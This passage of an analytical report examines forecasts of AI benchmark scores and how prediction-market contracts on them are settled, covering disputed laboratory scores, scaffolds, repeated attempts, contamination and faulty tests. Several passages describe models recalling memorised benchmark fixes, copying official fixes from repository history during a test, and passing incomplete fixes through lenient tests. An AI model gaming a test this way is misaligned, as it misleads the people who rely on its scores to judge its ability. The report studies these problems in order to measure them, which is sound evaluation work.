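Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Even with those ten points added, the median forecast would have been ten points too low. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two other likely reasons for the error. Some had judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Many also thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench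 might look dangerous.

OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. AI Digest also raised its figure for the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis, so the share of intervals containing the result may be out of date.

The intervals were well calibrated overall. Across the five tests, about 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, close to the 80% respondents were aiming for. But fewer than two-fifths of the people who answered gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. There were also only five results, and many intervals would have missed at once if Cybench had ended at 95%. The same respondents did worse on AI companies' revenue, where 57.7% of the intervals contained the true figure.

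People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

The survey's most accurate median, for FrontierMath, combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened and a month before it closed. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards, so the early respondents expected roughly 11% and the later ones roughly 51%. Binksmith and colleagues noted that o3 had already passed the early median, a year earlier than forecast.

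The combined median of 40% therefore depended on how many people had answered by 20 December. AI Futures Project, which helped write the survey, counts 138 early forecasters and 275 later ones on its leaderboard. AI Digest would have published a median near 11%, which was too low, if it had closed the survey the day before the announcement, and a median about as far off as the later group's if it had opened the survey the day after.

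Later respondents also tended to rank higher in the final results. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered after it. Later respondents therefore made up 83% of the top 40, compared with 67% of the whole field.

After o3, people predicted scores that were too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had made the same mistake and gave two reasons for it. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could handle both might be expected to score about 75%. But those levels don't cleanly separate the problems that models can solve from the ones they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The reviewer had also read too much into o3's sudden jump.

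The survey also gave later respondents a starting point that was too high. It listed o3 at 24%, based on OpenAI's own testing, but o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. A forecaster who added a year's expected progress to 24% would therefore have started about five points too high, which could explain half of the later group's error.

The same announcement had a less obvious effect on forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts and the survey allowed only one, so the best eligible score in December was about 62%. Respondents who started from 71.7% would have greatly underestimated the progress needed to reach the high 80s under the survey's rules. Others started too low because AI Digest took several weeks to update the 55% figure on the form. The median was still seven points too high, so the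 respondents who expected rapid progress must have outweighed those who started too low.

### The survey and Manifold's copies of its questions

Two problems get in the way of a direct comparison with Manifold: the forecasts are in different forms, and they come from different dates.

A survey median is a single number, so its distance from the result measures only how far off it was. The ranked probability score for a bucket market also reflects how confident the traders were. Converting the survey into probabilities by counting answers can overstate the group's confidence. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that a score will exceed 50%. All 100 would give a median forecast above 50%, so counting answers would put the probability at 100% instead of 70%.

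A continuous version of the ranked probability score puts both on the same scale. Let F(x) be the probability that a forecast gives to a result of x or lower, and let O(x) be 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

The CRPS is in the same units as the test score, and lower is better. When the forecast is a single number, F jumps from 0 to 1 at the forecast and O jumps from 0 to 1 at the result. F and O differ by 1 between those two points and are equal everywhere else, so the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the result. For example, a forecast of 88% and a result of 80.9% give a CRPS of 7.1 points.

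The table applies this formula to the survey's medians and to prices from Manifold's cash markets, assuming that traders spread their probability evenly within each range.

| Test | Result | Survey median | Survey CRPS | Market median | Market CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 40% | 0.7 | 56% | 10.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 7.1 | 86% | 3.4 |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 20 | 81% | 5.5 |
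| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 0.10 |

The survey did better on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and the markets did better on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The scoring rule treats a survey median as if respondents were certain of it, so it gives too much credit for a lucky median and too large a penalty for a bad one. Including the respondents' actual uncertainty would improve the survey's score for Cybench and make its score for FrontierMath a little worse.

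The FrontierMath row also makes the survey look better than it should, because a third of its respondents answered before o3's score was available. It is fairer to compare the market with those who answered afterwards. Their median of roughly 51% has a CRPS of about 10, practically the same as the market's, and both forecasts erred in the same direction.

The market and survey dates match only approximately. The RE-Bench prices come from 10 January, while the survey was still open. Manifold's first FrontierMath market has prices from 18 January, two days before the survey closed, but its top range was so wide that it included forecasts of both 40% and 90%. The other prices in the table come from 12 and 13 February. By then, traders knew that o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath, which survey respondents could not have known.

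None of the four markets had more than 15 traders. Manifold's Cybench market, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*, had seven, and its RE-Bench market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, had four.

The Cybench market's success may be due more to how its ranges were set than to its traders. Their prices for the six ranges were all between 9% and 23%, close to an even split. Three of the ranges covered scores of 75% or more, so equal prices alone would have produced a median of about 74%, much closer to the result than the survey's 62%. The traders' prices did improve on equal ones, with a ranked probability score of 0.08 instead of 0.11 (lower is better). In the RE-Bench market, the traders' prices scored 0.11, about the same as equal prices would have.

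Other small groups did no better on these questions. Soon after the Metaculus versions opened, three forecasters had a median forecast of 62.3% for Cybench, almost the same as the survey's, and three had a median of 52.3% for OSWorld, which was 20 points too low.

A market's forecast can also change after a survey has closed. By late October 2025, the median in Manifold's SWE-bench market had fallen to about 83%, closer to the result than the survey's 88%. But in the FrontierMath market, most of the probability was below 35% by then. The survey's median from nine months earlier was more accurate than the market's, even though traders had seen nearly the whole year's progress.

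### Individual forecasters and expert panels

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third overall in the survey despite overestimating progress on nearly every test. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and reviewed them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. On FrontierMath, however, o3 exceeded her forecast almost at once. She also underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined when the figure was about $30.5 billion.

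Her January 2026 forecasts have so far tended to be too low. She expected the best score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath to be about 80% at the end of the year, close to what Manifold's traders expected in March. She also predicted that the longest METR time horizon would be 24 hours, meaning that a model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, she already considered that forecast too cautious.

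Cotra also listed ten practical tasks, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and achieved perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely, but were nowhere near organising a wedding, which she had thought unlikely. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. She scored the list herself, with help from two AI models, and several tasks were too loosely defined for a contract.

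AI Futures Project was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Its scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares this error with the survey's.

Expert panels have the advantage of asking the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The experts appear to have underestimated progress on at least one test, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, which is a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. Their median forecast for 2026 was reportedly 14%, but a model has reportedly already reached 33%. The best score can't fall before the end of the year, so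 if these figures are right, the forecast will be at least 19 percentage points too low.

The panel's forecasts of METR time horizons have not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the stricter version, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months.

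Superforecasters also expected models to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate sooner than experts did. Their median was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. In the 2022 contest, superforecasters had been more pessimistic than experts on all four AI questions.

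## Whose score counts when laboratories and independent testers disagree?

OpenAI (2025) reported on 31 January that its small model o3-mini had solved over 32% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the same model and got 11%. At that point, people who had bet on a score above 30% had won only if OpenAI's figure counted under their contract.

### How one model gets several scores

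Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes, in order, the choices involved in testing a model. The tester writes a prompt, picks a scaffold, prepares the model's environment, connects to the model and grades its answers. On simple tests, the prompt has little effect on current models' scores. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that could be due to chance. Other choices can change a score much more, as these results from OpenAI and Epoch AI show.

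| What differed | Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: open-source, or OpenAI's internal tools | o3-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 39% or 61% |
| Budget: 100,000 or a million tokens per problem | GPT-5, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 25% or 29% |
| Attempts: one, or any of 32 | GPT-5, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 29% or 46% |
| Questions: 237 of the private problems, or the other 53 | GPT-5.4 Pro, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 52% or 42% |

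The scaffold matters most on tests that take many steps, such as SWE-bench. In Epoch AI's comparison, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The scaffold also determines which tools a model has. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection of runs had solved. Epoch AI thought web search was the likely reason.

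A larger budget helps only when the model would otherwise run out. GPT-5 exceeded the smaller limit on 3% of the problems, so some of its four-point gain was probably luck. Epoch AI made the larger budget standard in November 2025. The outcome of a contract that relies on its leaderboard can therefore depend on when Epoch AI ran the test.

Repeated attempts can raise a score in two quite different ways. Under pass@k, the grader sees every attempt and gives credit if any of them is right. Alternatively, the scaffold can collect several attempts, compare them without seeing the answer key and submit only the most common answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers never coincide. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is:

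1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94

The right answer wins the vote if it appears at least twice, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ = 0.74

On such a problem, voting raises the success rate from 30% to 74%, even though the model submits only one answer. Real gains are smaller because models often repeat the same mistake.

The choice of questions also affects scores, though this effect is easy to confuse with chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. The model did better on the first group in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant.

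Technical failures can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI tests most models through an API, a connection that lets one program send questions to another. When it tested Gemini 3 Pro, the connection failed repeatedly on ten of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI marked them wrong after at least ten retries each. The model scored 38%, or about 110 correct answers. Polymarket's contract on Gemini 3 reaching 40% by the end of January 2026 required 116. At its usual success rate, the model would have solved about four of the ten lost problems and still fallen just short, but a slightly luckier run could have paid the YES side.

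### The 32% that settled the 30% contracts

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved YES on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The rules required a reported average above 30.0% from any fully automated method. Credible reports counted, including blog posts, and the creator could decide whether a result was valid. Cheating, such as training on the test set, would disqualify a score. OpenAI's report met the terms as written. OpenAI called the numbers provisional, but the rules didn't require anyone to confirm them.

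The other 30% contract on Manifold named no resolution source. Its description only repeated Epoch AI's introduction to the test. A trader pointed to the 32% score, asked why the market was still open and appealed to the moderators. The market resolved YES on 20 February. Another trader had asked whether the tests were consistent, because OpenAI reported 5.8% for an older small model on a single attempt, while the original FrontierMath paper reported scores under 2% for models of that generation. A gap for the older model too suggests that OpenAI's way of testing produced higher scores in general.

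Manifold's first bucket market for the end of 2025 also resolved early, to its top range of 30–100%. On the market that replaced it, a trader called bens asked why. Bayesian, who had also created the 30% contract that settled in January, defended the decision with an argument about the purpose of a benchmark score.

Bens saw no reason to trust a company's internal numbers, because companies choose which tests to report, can rerun a test and publish the best result, and have strong incentives to do both. Bens also argued that a score is useful only when compared with others measured the same way. OpenAI's figure was more than twice Epoch AI's, so bens considered it as uninformative as an exam result from a student who had unlimited time, internet access and ten tries.

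Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was genuine. They replied that running a test ten times and hiding the nine worst results would be malpractice, but that letting a system make many attempts and check its own work is just a different set-up, as long as it never sees the answers. They thought the whole system's capability mattered more than the model's alone, because a better scaffold can make the same model far more useful. They also noted that the market's resolution source was AI Digest, not Epoch AI.

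The evidence gives both bens and Bayesian some support. Epoch AI found that companies' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent results, which is evidence against routine fabrication. But as bens argued about a similar comparison, such a simple test leaves little room for the practices they were worried about. *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available products to find out what current AI can do. Bens wanted to compare models, but the contracts depended on whether any AI system had reached 30%, which favours Bayesian's reading.

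How OpenAI reached 32% remains unclear. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290, but it lacked "full insight into their methods". The different problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If the larger set contains all 180, then even a model that failed every added problem would score 20%, nine points above Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI also noted in the post that OpenAI reported nearly the same success rate on the hardest problems (28%) as on the whole set (32%), which was not the case in Epoch AI's own run.

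AI Digest's rule caps costs at the price of equivalent human work but does not specify who has to run the test. Eli Lifland, who judged the question, told traders on the first Manifold market that voting among many attempts was acceptable within that budget, since people can also try several approaches. OpenAI's 32% could therefore count, but only if the run cost no more than the cap. Bayesian didn't know whether AI Digest had accepted the score, and said that if not, "we" would probably have to "unresolve" the earlier market.

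Gemini 3 Pro scored above 30% in Epoch AI's own run after the model came out in November, and AI Digest's final figure for the year was 40.7%. The contracts would therefore have paid YES under either side's rule, though about ten months later under bens's. By December, OpenAI's claimed score for GPT-5.2 differed from AI Digest's accepted figure by only about one problem.

OpenAI's larger model o3 had caused a similar dispute. In December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI's first results for the released model, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates to 18 April 2025, gave it a score of about 10%. Even the highest o3 score in Epoch AI's figures was 18.7%.

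The two organisations had tested slightly different things. BusinessGhana reported that the 25% probably came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, in line with Epoch AI's result, but only the higher figure made headlines. A contract that required 20% from "o3" would have paid out on the December announcement but not on any Epoch AI run.

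### How the wording decides the outcome

The two o3-mini scores show how much a contract's outcome can depend on its wording. Suppose four contracts had asked whether o3-mini would score at least 30% on FrontierMath by 30 June 2025.

| What the contract accepts | Deciding score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any credible report | OpenAI's 32% | YES |
| Epoch AI's leaderboard only | Epoch AI's 11% | NO |
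| Epoch AI first, but also credible reporting | either | a judge has to choose |
| AI Digest's rule | 32%, if the run cost no more than human work | depends on a cost OpenAI did not give |

Many contracts do not make clear whose score counts. In Struct's copy of the terms, the Polymarket contract on a 90% score in 2025 had no rule for a disagreement between Epoch AI and credible reporting. Manifold's market on the top score of 2025 relied on a rough consensus of AI experts and excluded results on a "partial version" of the test. That exclusion could have led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's result on 180 problems counted.

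Traders have to price this uncertainty along with the model's ability. Let B be the chance that the independent leaderboard shows the required score by the deadline, L the chance that only a laboratory's own score reaches it, and a the chance that the judge accepts the laboratory's score. Then:

P(YES) = B + L × a

With invented values of 10% for B and 30% for L, a contract is worth 10 cents if laboratories' scores never count and 40 cents if they always do. If the wording is vague and a, the chance that they count, is 50%, the contract is worth 25 cents. The same expectations about a model can therefore justify very different prices. Bayesian was 95% confident that OpenAI's score was genuine, but whether AI Digest would accept it was a separate question.

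Polymarket later tightened its wording. *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* excludes studies that are not on Epoch AI's leaderboard. *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* has the same rule. An unofficial May 2026 copy of the second contract shows prices of 66% for a score of at least 60% and 25% for at least 70%. A laboratory's announcement would not be enough to resolve either contract unless someone invoked the clause that allows credible reporting.

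Polymarket's exclusion can also apply to Epoch AI's own work. The rules' example of a study that doesn't count is a post from Epoch AI's X account. Epoch AI sometimes tests models by hand, typing problems into an app because the model has no API or the API keeps failing. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model's 29% was obtained this way, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on Tier 4 as a manual run on the ChatGPT website. Such a score counts for Polymarket only if Epoch AI puts it on the leaderboard.

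On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% both in the web app and through the API, solving six of 48 problems each time. Only four of the solved problems were the same, so the matching scores reflect a fair amount of chance.

Independent testers sometimes have ties to the companies they test. Google commissioned Epoch AI's evaluation of Deep Think, and xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch AI says it kept editorial control in both cases. Using a single named leaderboard still helps, because models tested there face roughly the same conditions and traders know where to look.

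Settling a contract from a single web page also lets whoever edits that page determine the outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War to determine whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before resolution, the maps falsely showed the town as captured, and the contract paid YES. The institute later said the change was unapproved, and it dismissed a staff member. There's no evidence that anyone has done this to an AI leaderboard, but a contract with a single source has little defence against it.

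Some creators notice the problem only after trading has begun. Bayesian also ran a Manifold market on the characteristics of the leading FrontierMath model at the end of 2025. On 6 November they realised that the rules didn't specify whether to identify the leader by Epoch AI's runs or by the highest reported score. If o3-mini's 32% counted, an option for OpenAI's o1 family could arguably have resolved YES. In Epoch AI's runs, GPT-5 and Google's Deep Think were tied at 29%. Bayesian proposed asking someone uninvolved to decide if necessary. GPT-5.2's higher score in December made the choice easier, and the market resolved in favour of OpenAI and its GPT series.

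### The same problem on the other two tests

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam depend on whether the model could use tools, whether the questions with images were included, and which organisation ran the test. OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web, answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly in February 2025. Two months later, the best model on Scale AI's leaderboard was at 18.8%. A contract on whether a model would reach 25% by then would have paid out if it was settled by OpenAI's report, but not if it was settled by the leaderboard.

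The text-only version leaves out the questions with images, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the full set. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the text-only questions, while the best score on Scale AI's full set that autumn was 54.8%. A contract with a 55% threshold that didn't specify the set could plausibly resolve yes or no.

The official boards have been closer to each other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Scale AI's board and 38.3% on the Center for AI Safety's, a difference of about 20 questions out of 2,500. But Polymarket settles by Scale AI's board and Kalshi by the Center's, so a contract on a score of at least 38% would have paid on Kalshi but not on Polymarket. A laboratory's claim can differ from a board's score by much more, though sometimes the two are for different systems. xAI claimed 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, and the 24.5%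 that later appeared on an official board was for Grok 4.

Polymarket's *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 30% on Humanity's Last Exam* requires a listing on Scale AI's leaderboard, so Scale AI's procedure determines the tools and the question set. Polymarket's combined bet on Google was less clear to a casual reader, because Struct's summary doesn't give a source for the exam or FrontierMath scores and leaves the full rules to a separate document.

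On SWE-bench Verified, laboratories have reported scores on different numbers of tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for o3-mini, because those were the ones it had validated on its own systems. If a model solves n of m tested tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between these limits:

n/500 and (n + 500 − m)/500

OpenAI's main chart showed o3-mini at 48.9%, or 233 of 477 tasks. On the full set of 500, the score could be anywhere from 46.6% to 51.2%, depending on the 23 missing tasks, so a contract with a 50% threshold could in principle resolve either way.

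Missing tasks have probably mattered little. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculated that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI's 23 missing tasks may be different ones, but no plausible set of 23 could affect a score as much as the scaffold, which moved o3-mini from 39% to 61%. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for its later models, so this source of disagreement has shrunk.

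Whether repeated attempts count could also decide a contract on this test. A contract on a score of 70% would have paid out in December 2024 if it accepted OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, which was the best of five attempts. If AI Digest had been the judge, the contract would not have paid out until a later model reached 70%.

### When traders contest a settlement

On Manifold, disputes usually begin in the comments. The creator can respond, change their mind or ask someone else to decide, and traders can call in the moderators, as one did on the second 30% contract. Even a payout need not be final, as Bayesian's remark about unresolving a market shows. The drawback of this informality is that creators often trade in their own markets and so judge questions that affect their own balance.

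Kalshi determines its own outcomes and handles disputes itself, under rules it has filed with a federal regulator (The Defiant, *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, 2026). Traders know who is responsible for the ruling, but they must accept the exchange's reading of its own contract.

Polymarket sends a question to a vote among UMA holders after two disputes. A Wall Street Journal analysis published in May 2026 found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). The Defiant adds that in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

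Such votes have become common. The newsletter Market Briefs reports that 230 contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. It also reports that disputes over the past year covered nearly 2,000 contracts, with about $5 billion at stake.

Barron's (2026) found conflicts of interest even more often. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA votes had resolved over four months, some voters had active bets on the outcome in 36 (72%), and in all 36 their votes agreed with their bets. The difference between 72% and one in five is too large to be sampling error, so the two newspapers must have covered different periods, counted stakes differently or matched accounts to voters differently.

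That agreement doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, since a person who believes the answer is NO will bet on NO and vote for it. In its reply to Barron's, Polymarket pointed to the penalty for incorrect votes. But if a few large holders have bet on the same side and can decide the vote, the penalty falls on the people who disagree with them.

Polymarket can influence a vote on a contract's outcome without overruling it. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Some YES holders pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. Two minutes before the deadline, an employee posted the company's opinion that the answer was NO. Voters had no time to switch, so the company changed its opinion to match the expected result, and 99% voted YES. Voters almost always follow such statements, so a note from Polymarket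 would probably decide whether a manual test or a laboratory's blog post counted for a benchmark contract.

There is no known report of a UMA vote on an AI benchmark contract. The known controversies are about politics, war and finance, but with so many disputes each year, a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

A dispute over the timing of a bitcoin sale could easily recur with a benchmark. A contract with more than $60 million in trading asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May. YES traders argued that the date of the sale was what counted, while Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, according to The Defiant. Polymarket's contracts on Humanity's Last Exam avoid this problem by counting only scores that Scale AI lists by the deadline.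 Its FrontierMath contracts require only that a model "achieves" the score by then. If Epoch AI measured a winning score on 30 January and published it on 2 February, after a 31 January deadline, traders on both sides could reasonably claim to have won.

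## What happens to a contract when the test is leaked, faulty or revised?

Traders can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it should count. The model may have seen the answers, the test may mark correct answers wrong, or the test's makers may change the questions after a trader has bought shares. Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, so they help different sides of a threshold contract.

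| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answers in training or found them during the test | Up | YES |
| The marking rejects correct answers | Down | NO |
| The marking accepts incomplete answers | Up | YES |
| The makers correct faulty questions while the contract is open | Up | YES |

The last column assumes that the contract's terms don't cover the problem. Some do, and a clause about revised tests can turn a gain for YES into a loss.

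### Answers that models had already seen

The answers to SWE-bench Verified leak easily because the original programmers' fixes are online. Laboratories train models on many of the same projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company searched for signs of this exposure, called contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. It had the task's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A separate model judged how much new information each reply contained. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

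All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give the exact change in the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word.

A model can have memorized a fix without needing it to solve the task, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised scores. Better evidence comes from 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible but GPT-5.2 solved. In one, the tests required a new setting with a particular name, but the task description didn't ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

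Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had seen or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to play down the test, since its rival Anthropic held the record at the end of 2025, though OpenAI's own model was among those it found had seen tasks.

Models can also find answers during a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a model can copy the official fix for a software fault by searching the project's stored history, which includes changes made after the fault was reported. Epoch AI deletes this later history and blocks network access when it runs the benchmark. But it let models search the web in its manual tests on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Those problems are unpublished, and mathematicians look up papers too.

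### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A company that has a copy of a benchmark's problems can train on them even if they were never posted online. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that it had been a mistake not to be more open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had downloaded them only long after finalizing o3's training data.

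Outsiders can't check either assurance directly, but the split in GPT-5.4 Pro's scores that Epoch AI reported offers some indirect evidence:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If access to the solutions helped, the left-hand column should be higher in both rows. It is higher in only one, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro's results on Tier 4 don't suggest an advantage either, since five of the eight problems it solved over two runs were ones Epoch AI had withheld.

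The comparison could easily miss a modest effect. The smaller group in Tiers 1–3 has only 53 problems, so a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so it could have worked out the answers or trained on similar problems. Tier 4 is a cleaner test because OpenAI has never had the 20 withheld problems, but 20 is a small sample.

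These results don't show whether access helped o3-mini reach the 32% that settled contracts in early 2025. OpenAI ran that test itself and published no separate score for problems it had never seen.

### Marking that rejects correct answers

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified also looked for faulty tasks. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

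| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task of the first kind, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never used, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In one task of the second kind, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked for all three fixes even though the description covered only one fault.

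The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so this selection was bound to turn up many bad tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. The true rate is probably higher, but nobody can work it out from the 138, because the selection left out tasks that o3 passed consistently, including any that it passed because the tests were too lenient.

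Humanity's Last Exam has a similar selection problem, because a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature-search software and had experts check a sample.

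The exam's makers responded with their own reviews. In a later version of their paper, they put expert disagreement at about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and 15.4% for the public questions overall. Experts can sometimes defend different answers, so disagreement does not always mean an error. But if models earned no credit on 15% of the questions, none could score above 85%. That is a reason to be wary of Kalshi's contracts on scores of 85% and 90%, even at their May prices of 6 to 7 cents.

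### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that laboratories switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken.

This audit began with an automated filter that screened all 731 tasks, so the 30% is an estimate for the whole public set. The filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, while software engineers working separately counted 249. Neither group examined the other 445 as closely, so the true number could be higher.

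If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, the best score could not exceed 70%. The record is 80.3%, so the leading model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Some of the fixes may also have been in the models' training data. In February, OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well, although it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix.

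Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* still depends on this test. It resolves according to the public leaderboard on 1 January 2027. On 9 May, two months before OpenAI withdrew its support, 15 traders had produced these prices:

| Range of the top score | Price on 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| 40–49% | 1.7% |
| 50–59% | 3% |
| 60–69% | 3% |
| 70–79% | 10% |
| 80–89% | 39% |
| 90–100% | 44% |

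To score 90%, a model would have to pass about two-thirds of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. The top range therefore looks expensive at 44 cents, unless the test's maintainers repair the tasks before January. OpenAI's withdrawal doesn't affect the resolution, because the terms include no rule for faulty tasks and the leaderboard doesn't depend on OpenAI's approval. But if laboratories lose interest in the test, fewer strong models may appear on the leaderboard, which would make the lower ranges more likely.

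### The correction of FrontierMath

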